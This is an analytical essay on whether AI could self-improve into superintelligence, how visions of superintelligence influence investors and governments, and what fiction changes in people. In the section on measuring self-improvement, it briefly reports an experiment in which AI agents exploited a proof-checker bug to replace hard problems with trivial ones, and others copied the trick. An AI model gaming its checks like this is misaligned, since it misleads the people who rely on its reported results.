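AI could improve itself into superintelligence if each new system were better than the last at AI research by enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and we can't find out by measuring current progress. But there are other routes to superintelligence, so someone can expect it while doubting that there will be an intelligence explosion.

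Newport calls the self-improving machine an old trope. It is also an argument, and we can check its steps.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's

Good's reasoning in 1965 was roughly this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
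4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Chalmers spells out how step 4 follows from step 3. If people designed the first such machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine better than itself. This argument is less secure than it looks, because thousands of people would have worked together for decades to design the first machine. A machine could be a better engineer than each of them and still not outdo all of them together, unless it worked with many copies of itself. Good also doesn't say how much better each machine would be than the last.

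Chalmers's own version, from 2010, has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

He attaches the words "absent defeaters" to each premise. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon" within decades. He supports the second premise by pointing out that developers can usually extend a successful method. If they reach human-level AI through machine learning, for example, they can improve the learning method or train for longer.

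The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines were 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence would grow more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

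Chalmers also answers people who deny that intelligence is a single quantity. His argument requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since a better programmer could write a program that is a better programmer still. For this to produce superintelligence, other abilities would have to improve along with programming, or the programmer would have to be able to build systems that have them. He regards it as an open question how far this would happen.

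### The growth equation

Researchers often describe self-improvement with an equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*ᵖ

*I* is the system's intelligence on some scale, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* determines how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. With *k* = 1 and a starting level of 1, the equation gives these results:

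| *p* | Level at time 1 | Level at time 10 | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | Slower than exponential |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 1,024 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 2.72 | 22,026 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | Infinite | Infinite at time 10 |
| 2 | Infinite | – | Infinite at time 1 |

When *p* = 1, the level at time *t* is *e*ᵗ, so it always takes the same time to double. When *p* = 2, the level is 1/(1 − *t*). It reaches 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it grows without limit as *t* approaches 1. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real machine to become infinitely intelligent, but the equation might describe part of its rise before something else slows it down.

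In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), published in August, the philosopher Toby Ord explains what *p* could mean in research terms. He describes a model in which AI systems already do research as well as people do, and work on making AI more efficient. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. In this model:

*p* = 1 + λ − β

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It would be 1 if twice as many researchers made progress twice as fast, but it is usually lower because they duplicate one another's work. The number β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

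Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, which makes *p* 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency provides twice as many researchers, who do about 1.62 times as much useful work, but improvements become about 1.41 times as hard to find. Overall, progress is about 15 per cent faster, so the next doubling takes about 13 per cent less time. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. If we swap the values of λ and β, *p* is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

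So the outcome depends on which of two numbers is larger, and researchers can only estimate them roughly from past research, nearly all of it done by people. Small errors in these estimates matter a great deal. In the table, exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 give levels only about 10 per cent apart at time 1, but at time 10 the first gives 1,024 and the second gives infinity.

Ord points out that this model accounts for growth in the number of researchers but not in their intelligence. He thinks it may therefore underestimate what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

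### Reasons to expect growth to slow

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these models assume far too much growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, because fast growth seldom lasts. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

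One reason growth might slow is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. In computing, Thorstad points to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The research needed to sustain it increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that using AI to do the research wouldn't avoid the problem, because the discoveries themselves are getting harder.

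He is right, but the same figures show how a growing number of AI researchers could meet the growing need for research. Chips doubled about 21 times in that period, at one doubling every two years, so each doubling required only about 15 per cent more research than the last. If each doubling also let people run twice as many AI researchers, the supply of researchers would grow much faster than the need for them. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the same money could run eighteen times as many AI researchers after a little over a year. They add that this helps only with the thinking in research. AI researchers would still have to run experiments, and chip designers would still have to wait for factories.

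Thorstad calls such obstacles bottlenecks. Suppose AI could do nine-tenths of a research project instantly, but the remaining tenth, waiting for a model to train, took as long as ever. The project would go only ten times faster, however clever the AI was. Similar bottlenecks may explain why AI has raised programmers' coding activity much more than their software releases.

A bottleneck like this would prevent an explosion, but progress could still be fast. Ord notes that if research went ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

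Thorstad also argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only a steady rise in Elo ratings, the scores that rank players. Ord shows that this evidence is ambiguous because Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

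Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is stronger. Chalmers observes that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He argues that even then, a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

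### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, objected in a 2017 essay that no mind can become arbitrarily intelligent by itself. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the essay at length. Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture, so a clever child who grew up in the jungle would never learn to read, let alone do physics. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its biggest problems. He also argues that no individual can build a human-level AI, because that takes a civilisation, and he sees no reason to think a single AI could build a better one.

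The jungle comparison doesn't fit current AI very well, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and so starts with much of our culture.

MIRI's best reply is that chimpanzees live on the same planet as we do, but only people have built rockets, so differences between minds can matter enormously even in the same surroundings. We can't learn much about this by comparing people, because all human brains have nearly the same design, and even Einstein's wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's.

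MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Within three days it was far better than any person. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without centuries of accumulated human knowledge. But a computer can simulate a Go board perfectly, which it can't do for a cancer patient or a peace conference. AI research is somewhere in between, because researchers do most of it on computers but training a large model can take months.

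Chollet also claims that systems that improve themselves, such as science, make only linear progress in practice, because something always gets in the way. MIRI replies that the world economy is such a system and has grown exponentially. This counterexample refutes the general claim, but it doesn't make an intelligence explosion likely, because exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that something growing by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

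Chollet's objection is therefore a reason to expect slower improvement in fields that depend on experiments or other people, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible. MIRI set out only to answer his arguments, and doesn't claim to have shown that an explosion will happen.

### What an explosion would require

Ord's main contribution is to look at how long each round of improvement takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to finish one system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

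Suppose that *p* = 2 but the system can improve only once a year. Each year it adds the square of its current level, so starting from 1 it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is very fast, but the level is still finite after any number of years, whereas in the continuous version it would be infinite after one. Any minimum generation time keeps the level finite, because only a finite number of improvements can happen in a given period.

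Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined machines that double the speed of computers and then, because they now think twice as fast, need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

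Ord proves that growth reaches infinity if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Shrinking generation times don't always meet the first condition. If successive generations took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would eventually exceed any number of years. The improvements don't have to grow, and can even shrink if they do so slowly enough.

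Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but such improvements would probably run out soon if nothing else changed. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI took over research from people, settle into very fast exponential growth once AI did all of it, and finally level off. Nobody has measured the limits that determine whether it would level off far above human ability or only a little above it.

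The answer can also depend on how we measure intelligence. If a system's score goes 2, 4, 8, 16, it is growing exponentially, but its base-2 logarithm goes 1, 2, 3, 4, which is linear. Ord shows that growth may be faster than exponential on one scale but not on the other. Switching to a logarithm doesn't affect whether growth reaches infinity, because if a number rises without limit, so does its logarithm.

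Some other measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on the tasks being measured, this figure becomes infinite, even though the system's reliability may have risen only from 99.9 per cent to 100. Ord warns that METR's measure, the length of the tasks AI can complete, behaves somewhat like this. Effective compute has a similar weakness, because a system with unlimited computing power might still be poor at work whose results no computer can check.

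Ord also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. A system might improve slowly for years and then speed up, or improve explosively for a while and then stall. He still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion and slowing returns as some evidence against it. The limits of short-term measurement support Thorstad's complaint that Chalmers relied on one moment in history, but they are equally a problem for sceptics who rely on a few years of smooth progress.

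### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by an AI system. In experiments that tried it, he said, systems improved for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and people had made every major advance in AI model design since 2023. He added that annual spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

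The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent and the best models were already close to that. El Louadi's point that people still chose the goals, the data and the methods is better.

Since then, AI has taken on more of the work. Genewein and colleagues say that AI already speeds up AI research "to some degree", for example by making coding faster. AI systems also help design chips, and the answers they reach by reasoning at length can be used to train the next model. But Genewein and colleagues call these weak forms of self-improvement, because people are still involved.

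The best outside evidence is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Spending on computing power has also been growing quickly, which would speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, we couldn't tell from a single doubling whether an explosion had begun. The doubling could be the first of many, each quicker than the last, or it could result from AI speeding up half of the work enormously and the other half not at all. To distinguish between these, we would need to know whether progress keeps accelerating without continual increases in money and computing power. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how quickly they complete each cycle of improvement.

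Self-improvement might also stall if a system can't tell whether a change has made it better. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers. They describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement process that rewarded such tricks would make systems better at cheating rather than at mathematics. The checkers used for this year's famous proofs were much more reliable, but there is no equivalent for judging whether a system has become generally more intelligent.

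### Superintelligence without an explosion

Self-improvement is only one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues discuss. The other three are more computing power and data, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI systems working together.

The first is the easiest to forecast, because researchers have years of data on how models improve as they grow. Its main difficulty is that training data may run short. Practice in simulations can ease the shortage, but only where good simulations exist.

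New kinds of AI are much harder to predict. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends, and many researchers think systems will have to keep learning from experience to reach even AGI. A deeper problem may be that models depend on the human concepts they were trained on. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on what people knew before Newton could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If so, today's models may need a different way of learning from the physical world to go far beyond our own concepts.

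Groups of AI systems might get around this limit by dividing up the work, as people do. Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity if he had to grow his own food. AI systems could also coordinate in ways that people can't. The head of a large company can't talk to every employee every day, but an AI in that position could. It is unclear how much a group of near-identical systems would gain from specialising, but Genewein and colleagues think that numbers and speed alone could be enough.

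None of these three routes needs a feedback loop. Thorstad argues against a rapid and enormous rise in intelligence, so his case is compatible with reaching superintelligence more slowly. Some of his objections also apply to these routes. For example, larger models need more chips and electricity whether people or AI systems design them.

People could also block all four routes by deciding not to build superintelligence. Chalmers thinks a lack of will, or deliberate prevention, is more likely to stop an intelligence explosion than any technical limit. Genewein and colleagues also take this possibility seriously, but they think economic and military competition between countries might override a decision not to build it.

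## How do shared visions of superintelligence affect companies, investors and governments?

Shared visions of superintelligence probably help companies raise money and recruit staff, and politicians cite them in support of opposite policies. Nobody knows how large these effects are, because most of the research consists of close readings of essays and manifestos. If the visions help bring about superintelligence, then it isn't inevitable, but that is no reason to think it won't happen.

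### How a vision differs from a forecast

Sociologists have several terms for ideas about the future that lack some features of a weather forecast. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow names an event, a date and a probability, and we can check her record over a hundred such days. She needn't want it to rain, and the rain doesn't depend on whether anyone believes her.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented nuclear power as a dangerous force that a responsible state would contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of developing the nation. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes Jasanoff's later definition of imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized,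 and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". A vision held only by one novelist therefore doesn't qualify. Unlike a forecast, an imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live, and usually of who should be in charge.

The sociology of expectations, which Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed in 2006, studies how promises affect the present. According to Barkett's summary in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Unlike a forecast of rain, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can cause what it predicts, if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money.

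Investors in something new often have no past cases from which to calculate a probability, so they imagine how things might go and act as if they will go that way. The sociologist Jens Beckert calls these imagined outcomes "fictional expectations", though they may turn out to be accurate. A couple who open a restaurant, for example, have no data on that restaurant and can only imagine full tables, which they may eventually get.

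The same document can contain both visions and forecasts. Sam Altman writes that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now", but gives no date and nothing to measure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also offers a hopeful vision, but his guess that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years is specific enough to be proved wrong.

### From a promise to a machine

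Put together, these theories suggest that a vision can help to fulfil itself in four steps:

1. Someone with authority describes a future with superintelligence.
2. The description attracts money and staff.
3. The money and staff change what people build.
4. The results seem to confirm the description.

Authority matters because a claim that carries weight from the head of an AI company would, as Barkett says, carry none from an anonymous blogger. Heads of AI companies have often seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they also have a motive to exaggerate because they have something to sell.

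Companies then use the vision of superintelligence to raise money. O'Sullivan thinks the promise of humanity's last invention explains why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI and why investors value AI companies so highly before they have shown a steady path to profit. Vague promises may attract investment better than precise ones. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) contrasts broad technologies with insulin, which has such a narrow purpose that a failure is hard to recover from. A company that promises general intelligence can appeal to hospitals, banks and armies at once, and can change its plans without seeming to have failed.

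Large investments don't show that investors think superintelligence is likely. Suppose a venture capital fund pays $10 million for a stake that has a 5 per cent chance of growing fortyfold and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average, the stake is worth:

0.05 × 40 × $10 million = $20 million

If the possible return is large enough, a fund should make an investment even though it will probably lose everything. A fund's investment in superintelligence is therefore evidence that it considers the possible return large, but very little evidence of whether it expects the investment to succeed.

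Money then affects what gets built. O'Sullivan says that researchers who might have worked on AI that can explain its decisions instead join laboratories that make language models bigger. Governments can also become committed to these visions. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions create a "lock-in" because governments then need returns on their investments and need to keep their promises.

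In the Google DeepMind estimates, company spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold each year, which multiplies effective compute by about 98 over five years (2.5⁵). That factor is a rough upper limit on how much shared visions of superintelligence could increase effective compute through hardware spending. Their real contribution must be smaller, since companies also buy hardware to serve paying customers. The limit doesn't include gains from any better algorithms that the extra money pays for.

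According to O'Sullivan, journalists who rely on AI companies for information treat every improvement in language models as a step towards AGI, which attracts more investors and researchers. That could happen even if the improvements led nowhere near superintelligence. This year's mathematical results don't depend on the public's mood, because enthusiasm can't make a proof checker accept an invalid proof, but an announcement that AGI has arrived does if it includes no definition or test.

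The first three steps can also happen if the promised machine never appears. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. Britain and the United States were alarmed enough to start large programmes of their own. The vision led three countries to commit money and researchers, but Japan's project ended without producing the computers its founders had described.

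### Two essays by company heads

Barkett, who is at Columbia University, compared two essays from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about 10,000. He looked for features that the essays share in spite of their different lengths and styles, and found four:

- Both men distance themselves from hype before making enormous promises. Amodei objects to leaders who talk like prophets, then goes on to imagine doubled lifespans and cures for most mental illness.
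- Both present AI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", as if nobody had to decide to build it.
- Both admit that there are risks without letting them change the conclusion. Altman says that it "will not be an entirely positive story", but that the upside is tremendous.
- Both make their companies seem necessary without discussing business. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or what the company owes its investors.

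Amodei also says he wants to avoid "sci-fi baggage", because science fiction brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. Barkett points out that Amodei objects more to how the ideas are presented than to the ideas themselves. Near the end of his essay, Amodei uses Iain M. Banks's science fiction novel *The Player of Games* to argue that liberal values are a winning strategy. He evidently knows how close his vision is to fiction, though this doesn't show that he got his predictions from it.

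Barkett concludes that the shared structure comes at least partly from the two companies' position, because rivals with different cultures have good reasons to sound different. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may also explain part of the similarity. The conclusion is plausible, but two essays are weak evidence for it. Rivals in other industries can sound alike too; banks, for example, all advertise that they are trustworthy. The study also has no comparison group. If professors with no stake in AI, or people raising money for a cancer charity, make the same four moves, then the structure may just be how people write hopeful essays about the future.

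Barkett is also rather hard on Amodei's list of five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, which includes the speed of the physical world and the need for data. He calls the list a real analytical effort, but says its function is to make the optimistic numbers look calculated. Even if he is right about its function, the limits are real, and readers can use them to criticise the numbers.

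### Three manifestos

Some visions of AI come from people who aren't building it. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps: MIRI, which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI already does. For each text, they asked what future it describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much choice people have.

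| | MIRI, *The Problem* | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Misaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity | Technology and growth bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Who matters most | Everyone, since all would lose | Entrepreneurs and engineers | People with little say in technology today |
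| Policy | Halt AI development or regulate it strictly worldwide | Leave developers free | Let communities reshape or refuse AI |

The differences between the camps show how much policy depends on which future people have in mind. But Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that each camp treats AI's course as predetermined, which narrows the policies that people consider. This doesn't fit their own descriptions of the camps very well. MIRI would have no reason to ask for a worldwide halt if nobody could stop superintelligence, and DAIR treats AI as something people can reject. Even Andreessen attacks regulators, which would be pointless if they couldn't slow AI down. Most of the camps' claims are better read as predictions of what will happen if people keep building AI in a certain way.

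Because the comparison uses only one text from each camp, it also can't show how common each view is or whether others in that camp share it.

### Deep hype

Ordinary hype is short-lived. Investors rush in because they fear missing an opportunity, and many are soon disappointed. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is different, and calls it "deep hype". Its promises are so large and so far in the future that they are nearly impossible to check now, which means the excitement can last much longer.

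He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep it going. Four are about the technology: what AGI is, what it would be for, when it would arrive and what it would be worth. The other five are about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. People fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, such as scenarios, metaphors and prototypes of things that don't exist yet. Unlike novels, these come from scientists and engineers, so hardly anyone thinks of them as fiction. Investors looking at a graph of what AI will be able to do in 2035, for example, may forget that somebody made it up.

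This is a useful warning about promises with no date or definition, but it applies much less to forecasts that people can soon check. For instance, *AI 2027* predicts that AI will be able to replace a company's best researchers in 2027, and we will know in about a year whether that is correct.

Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI an overpromise partly because he thinks nobody has shown that it is technically feasible. But whether a promise is excessive depends on what happens. At the end of 2024, anyone who promised that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis within two years would have seemed to be exaggerating, since most AI researchers thought a result of that kind was decades away. Calling AGI "hype" therefore can't settle whether it is feasible, because we need to know that before we can tell whether the word fits.

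### Did the visions cause anything?

Studies of visions can show what a vision promises and leaves out, but not whether it influenced anyone. Similarly, reading a shoe advertisement closely can't tell us whether it sold any shoes. For that we would need sales figures, preferably from some towns where the advertisement ran and some where it didn't. Barkett describes the essays as attempts to establish a vision and says he has no evidence about how readers responded.

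Another possible explanation is that companies write grander essays because their models are improving, in which case the technology is causing the vision. Investors may also care more about customers than about essays, since OpenAI and Anthropic already have very large revenues. Visions probably mattered more in OpenAI's early years, when it had little to sell.

To separate these explanations, researchers could look at what investors wrote privately when they decided to invest, or compare companies that had similar models but made different promises. Documents addressed to lawmakers would also help. Oldenburg and Papyshev mention a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act, which found that interest groups had conflicting visions of what AI is and how far the law should guide it. Tracing a phrase from one of these responses into the final law would give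 much better evidence of influence than finding a similarity between two essays.

### Does the prophecy serve power?

O'Sullivan goes further and calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". In his view, company heads warn of disaster to look indispensable, then use the race to build AI to justify unlimited spending. They escape democratic control by claiming that only they are responsible enough to build it. He thinks the usual prediction that AGI will arrive in five to twenty years is convenient, because that is soon enough to justify huge investments but far enough away that nobody has to answer for the prediction. Meanwhile, people already affected by algorithms, such as closely monitored warehouse workers, get less attention.

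The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, similarly argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that supporters of AGI now use its promise to end other arguments. If a future machine will solve climate change, for example, they can excuse almost any amount of electricity used to build it.

O'Sullivan's best example is the fight over OpenAI in November 2023. The board fired Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was about profit", not saving humanity. The episode shows that money and staff counted for more than the board's formal authority. It is weaker evidence of what the employees believed, since people who sincerely expect superintelligence may want it built by a leader they trust.

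The theory also does not easily explain why some politicians use the same vision against the companies. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would need the department's approval before releasing their systems to the public. A day earlier, President Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Both Sanders and Trump take superintelligence seriously, but Sanders wants to ban it and Trump wants America to build it first.

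A vision of superintelligence can serve people with different aims, including those who want to take power away from AI companies. O'Sullivan complains that governments have aimed their strictest rules at the most powerful models and at future dangers. Those rules may neglect warehouse workers, but they fall mainly on the companies that he says are escaping oversight. His point about conveniently distant dates is also weaker now, because several prominent forecasters expect the crucial steps in 2027, soon enough that they could be proved wrong.

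### The "Super Intelligence" order

The clearest case of a government adopting the language of superintelligence is the executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. In his United Nations speech a week earlier, he said that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The order directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order also states that officials "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms where it applies. It sets no deadline for agencies to switch.

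Very little else changed. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old name. The order also keeps the old legal definition, so companies had to obey the same federal rules about AI on 30 September as on 28 September. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, but only Congress can put one into law.

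The main practical result is that "SI" and "AI" are now both in use. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey warns that organisations will see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies still use "AI". Federal agencies also mix the terms. Giella found that the State Department describes an agreement on supply chains as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times on the same page.

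The order changes the meaning of "superintelligence" more than it changes the law. Spam filters count as Super Intelligence under the order's definition, so the United States has had it for decades, whereas under Bostrom's definition it is an open question whether anyone will ever build one. The order has therefore produced the apparent confirmation, the last step in the list above, without anyone building a new system.

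Mixing up the two meanings causes problems. The bill that Sanders and Casar presented defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The order's definition is broad enough to include spam filters, so anyone who applied it to the bill would think Sanders and Casar wanted to ban them. The White House has also launched a competition for children to explore "super intelligence", and anyone who applied the bill's definition there would think children were being encouraged to explore the kind of AI the bill is meant to ban. Lawyers can look up which definition applies, but people listening to a speech can't hear the capital letters and space that distinguish the two terms in writing.

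Even so, researchers can keep using "superintelligence" in Bostrom's older sense if they say that is what they mean. Chemists call most carbon compounds organic, including those in petrol, and aren't confused when a supermarket uses the word differently. Politicians will find it harder to keep the older sense, because the public has to understand them without a definition.

The order is also weak evidence that the vision has changed what the government does. It shows that the vocabulary has reached the highest level of government, which is part of what Jasanoff means by institutional support. But its instructions are about words and a proposed legal definition, and they don't commit anyone to building a machine that surpasses people.

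### Self-fulfilling hopes and self-serving doubts

Shared expectations of superintelligence could help to produce it and still be correct. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Chip companies planned around Moore's law, and from the 1990s the industry published roadmaps of what companies would need to have ready and when. Chipmakers couldn't plan new chips without new machines, which toolmakers would develop only if they expected someone to make the chips. Both could start work because they expected the doubling to continue. The prediction came true partly because the industry acted on it.

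This also weakens the debunking argument, which requires a belief to have no connection with the truth. A self-fulfilling belief is connected to the truth because it helps make itself true. But belief alone wasn't enough. Moore's law held for decades because physics allowed smaller transistors and engineers found ways to make them. The founders of the fifth-generation project were also confident, but they had no method that worked. Whether superintelligence turns out more like Moore's law or the fifth-generation project depends on the technology.

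If superintelligence will arrive only because enough people expect it and fund it, then it is not inevitable, because they could also decide not to fund it. O'Sullivan is right to be suspicious of executives who say that nobody can stop progress, which he translates as "you can't stop us".

Critics can't consistently call superintelligence an empty fantasy and also say that the prophecy is bringing it about. When O'Sullivan calls the prophecy self-fulfilling, he seems to mean that money will draw AI research towards ever larger models and leave the alternatives underfunded, which could happen whether or not the larger models ever become superintelligent.

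Doubt about superintelligence can also serve powerful interests. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum argued that AI companies might promote such doubt to avoid regulation, much as tobacco companies spent decades promoting doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He thought this would probably work because the subject is uncertain and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to quote. He considered most of the scepticism he saw in 2018 to be honest.

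Andreessen comes close to what Baum had in mind. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, he dismisses critics in his manifesto as "Luddites" or "communists" and links their worries to *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. He accepts that AI will be powerful but doubts that it is dangerous, and Baum counts that doubt as a form of scepticism about superintelligence. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, which stand to gain if governments leave them alone.

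A company could profit by promising superintelligence to investors while playing it down to regulators. Researchers could test for this by comparing what each company tells the two audiences in the same month. If the predicted dates and dangers differed, we would have good reason to distrust the company, though we still wouldn't know which version was closer to the truth.

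## What has fiction been shown to change in people and in AI systems?

Science fiction gives people vivid pictures of AI disasters, but researchers haven't shown that it makes anyone expect superintelligence. There is better evidence that stories can change AI systems. In several experiments, language models behaved more like the characters in the documents they learned from. The effect often shrank or disappeared in tests unlike those documents.

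The evidence about people is relevant to the debunking argument, whose premise is that people expect superintelligence because of science fiction. A good test would be to randomly assign people to watch either *The Terminator* or a film without computers, then ask both groups a few months later how likely they think superintelligence is. The studies so far are weaker, and hardly any include questions about superintelligence itself.

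### What students in Budapest imagine and expect

Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 Budapest university students aged 19 to 23 for *Envisioning AI futures*, half in 2021–22, before ChatGPT came out, and half in 2024–25. None was taking a scientific or technical degree. The researchers asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

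The students imagined bad futures easily. One said, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of them had brought it up too. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Their descriptions of good futures were shorter and closer to the present, with robots washing the dishes and houses that obey spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

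But the students mostly didn't expect the disasters they described. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it greatly exaggerated some truth, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more hopeful about AI because they found the films too gloomy. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they sound like a film plot. So fiction could make some people expect superintelligence less, or later, while the debunking argument depends on the opposite effect.

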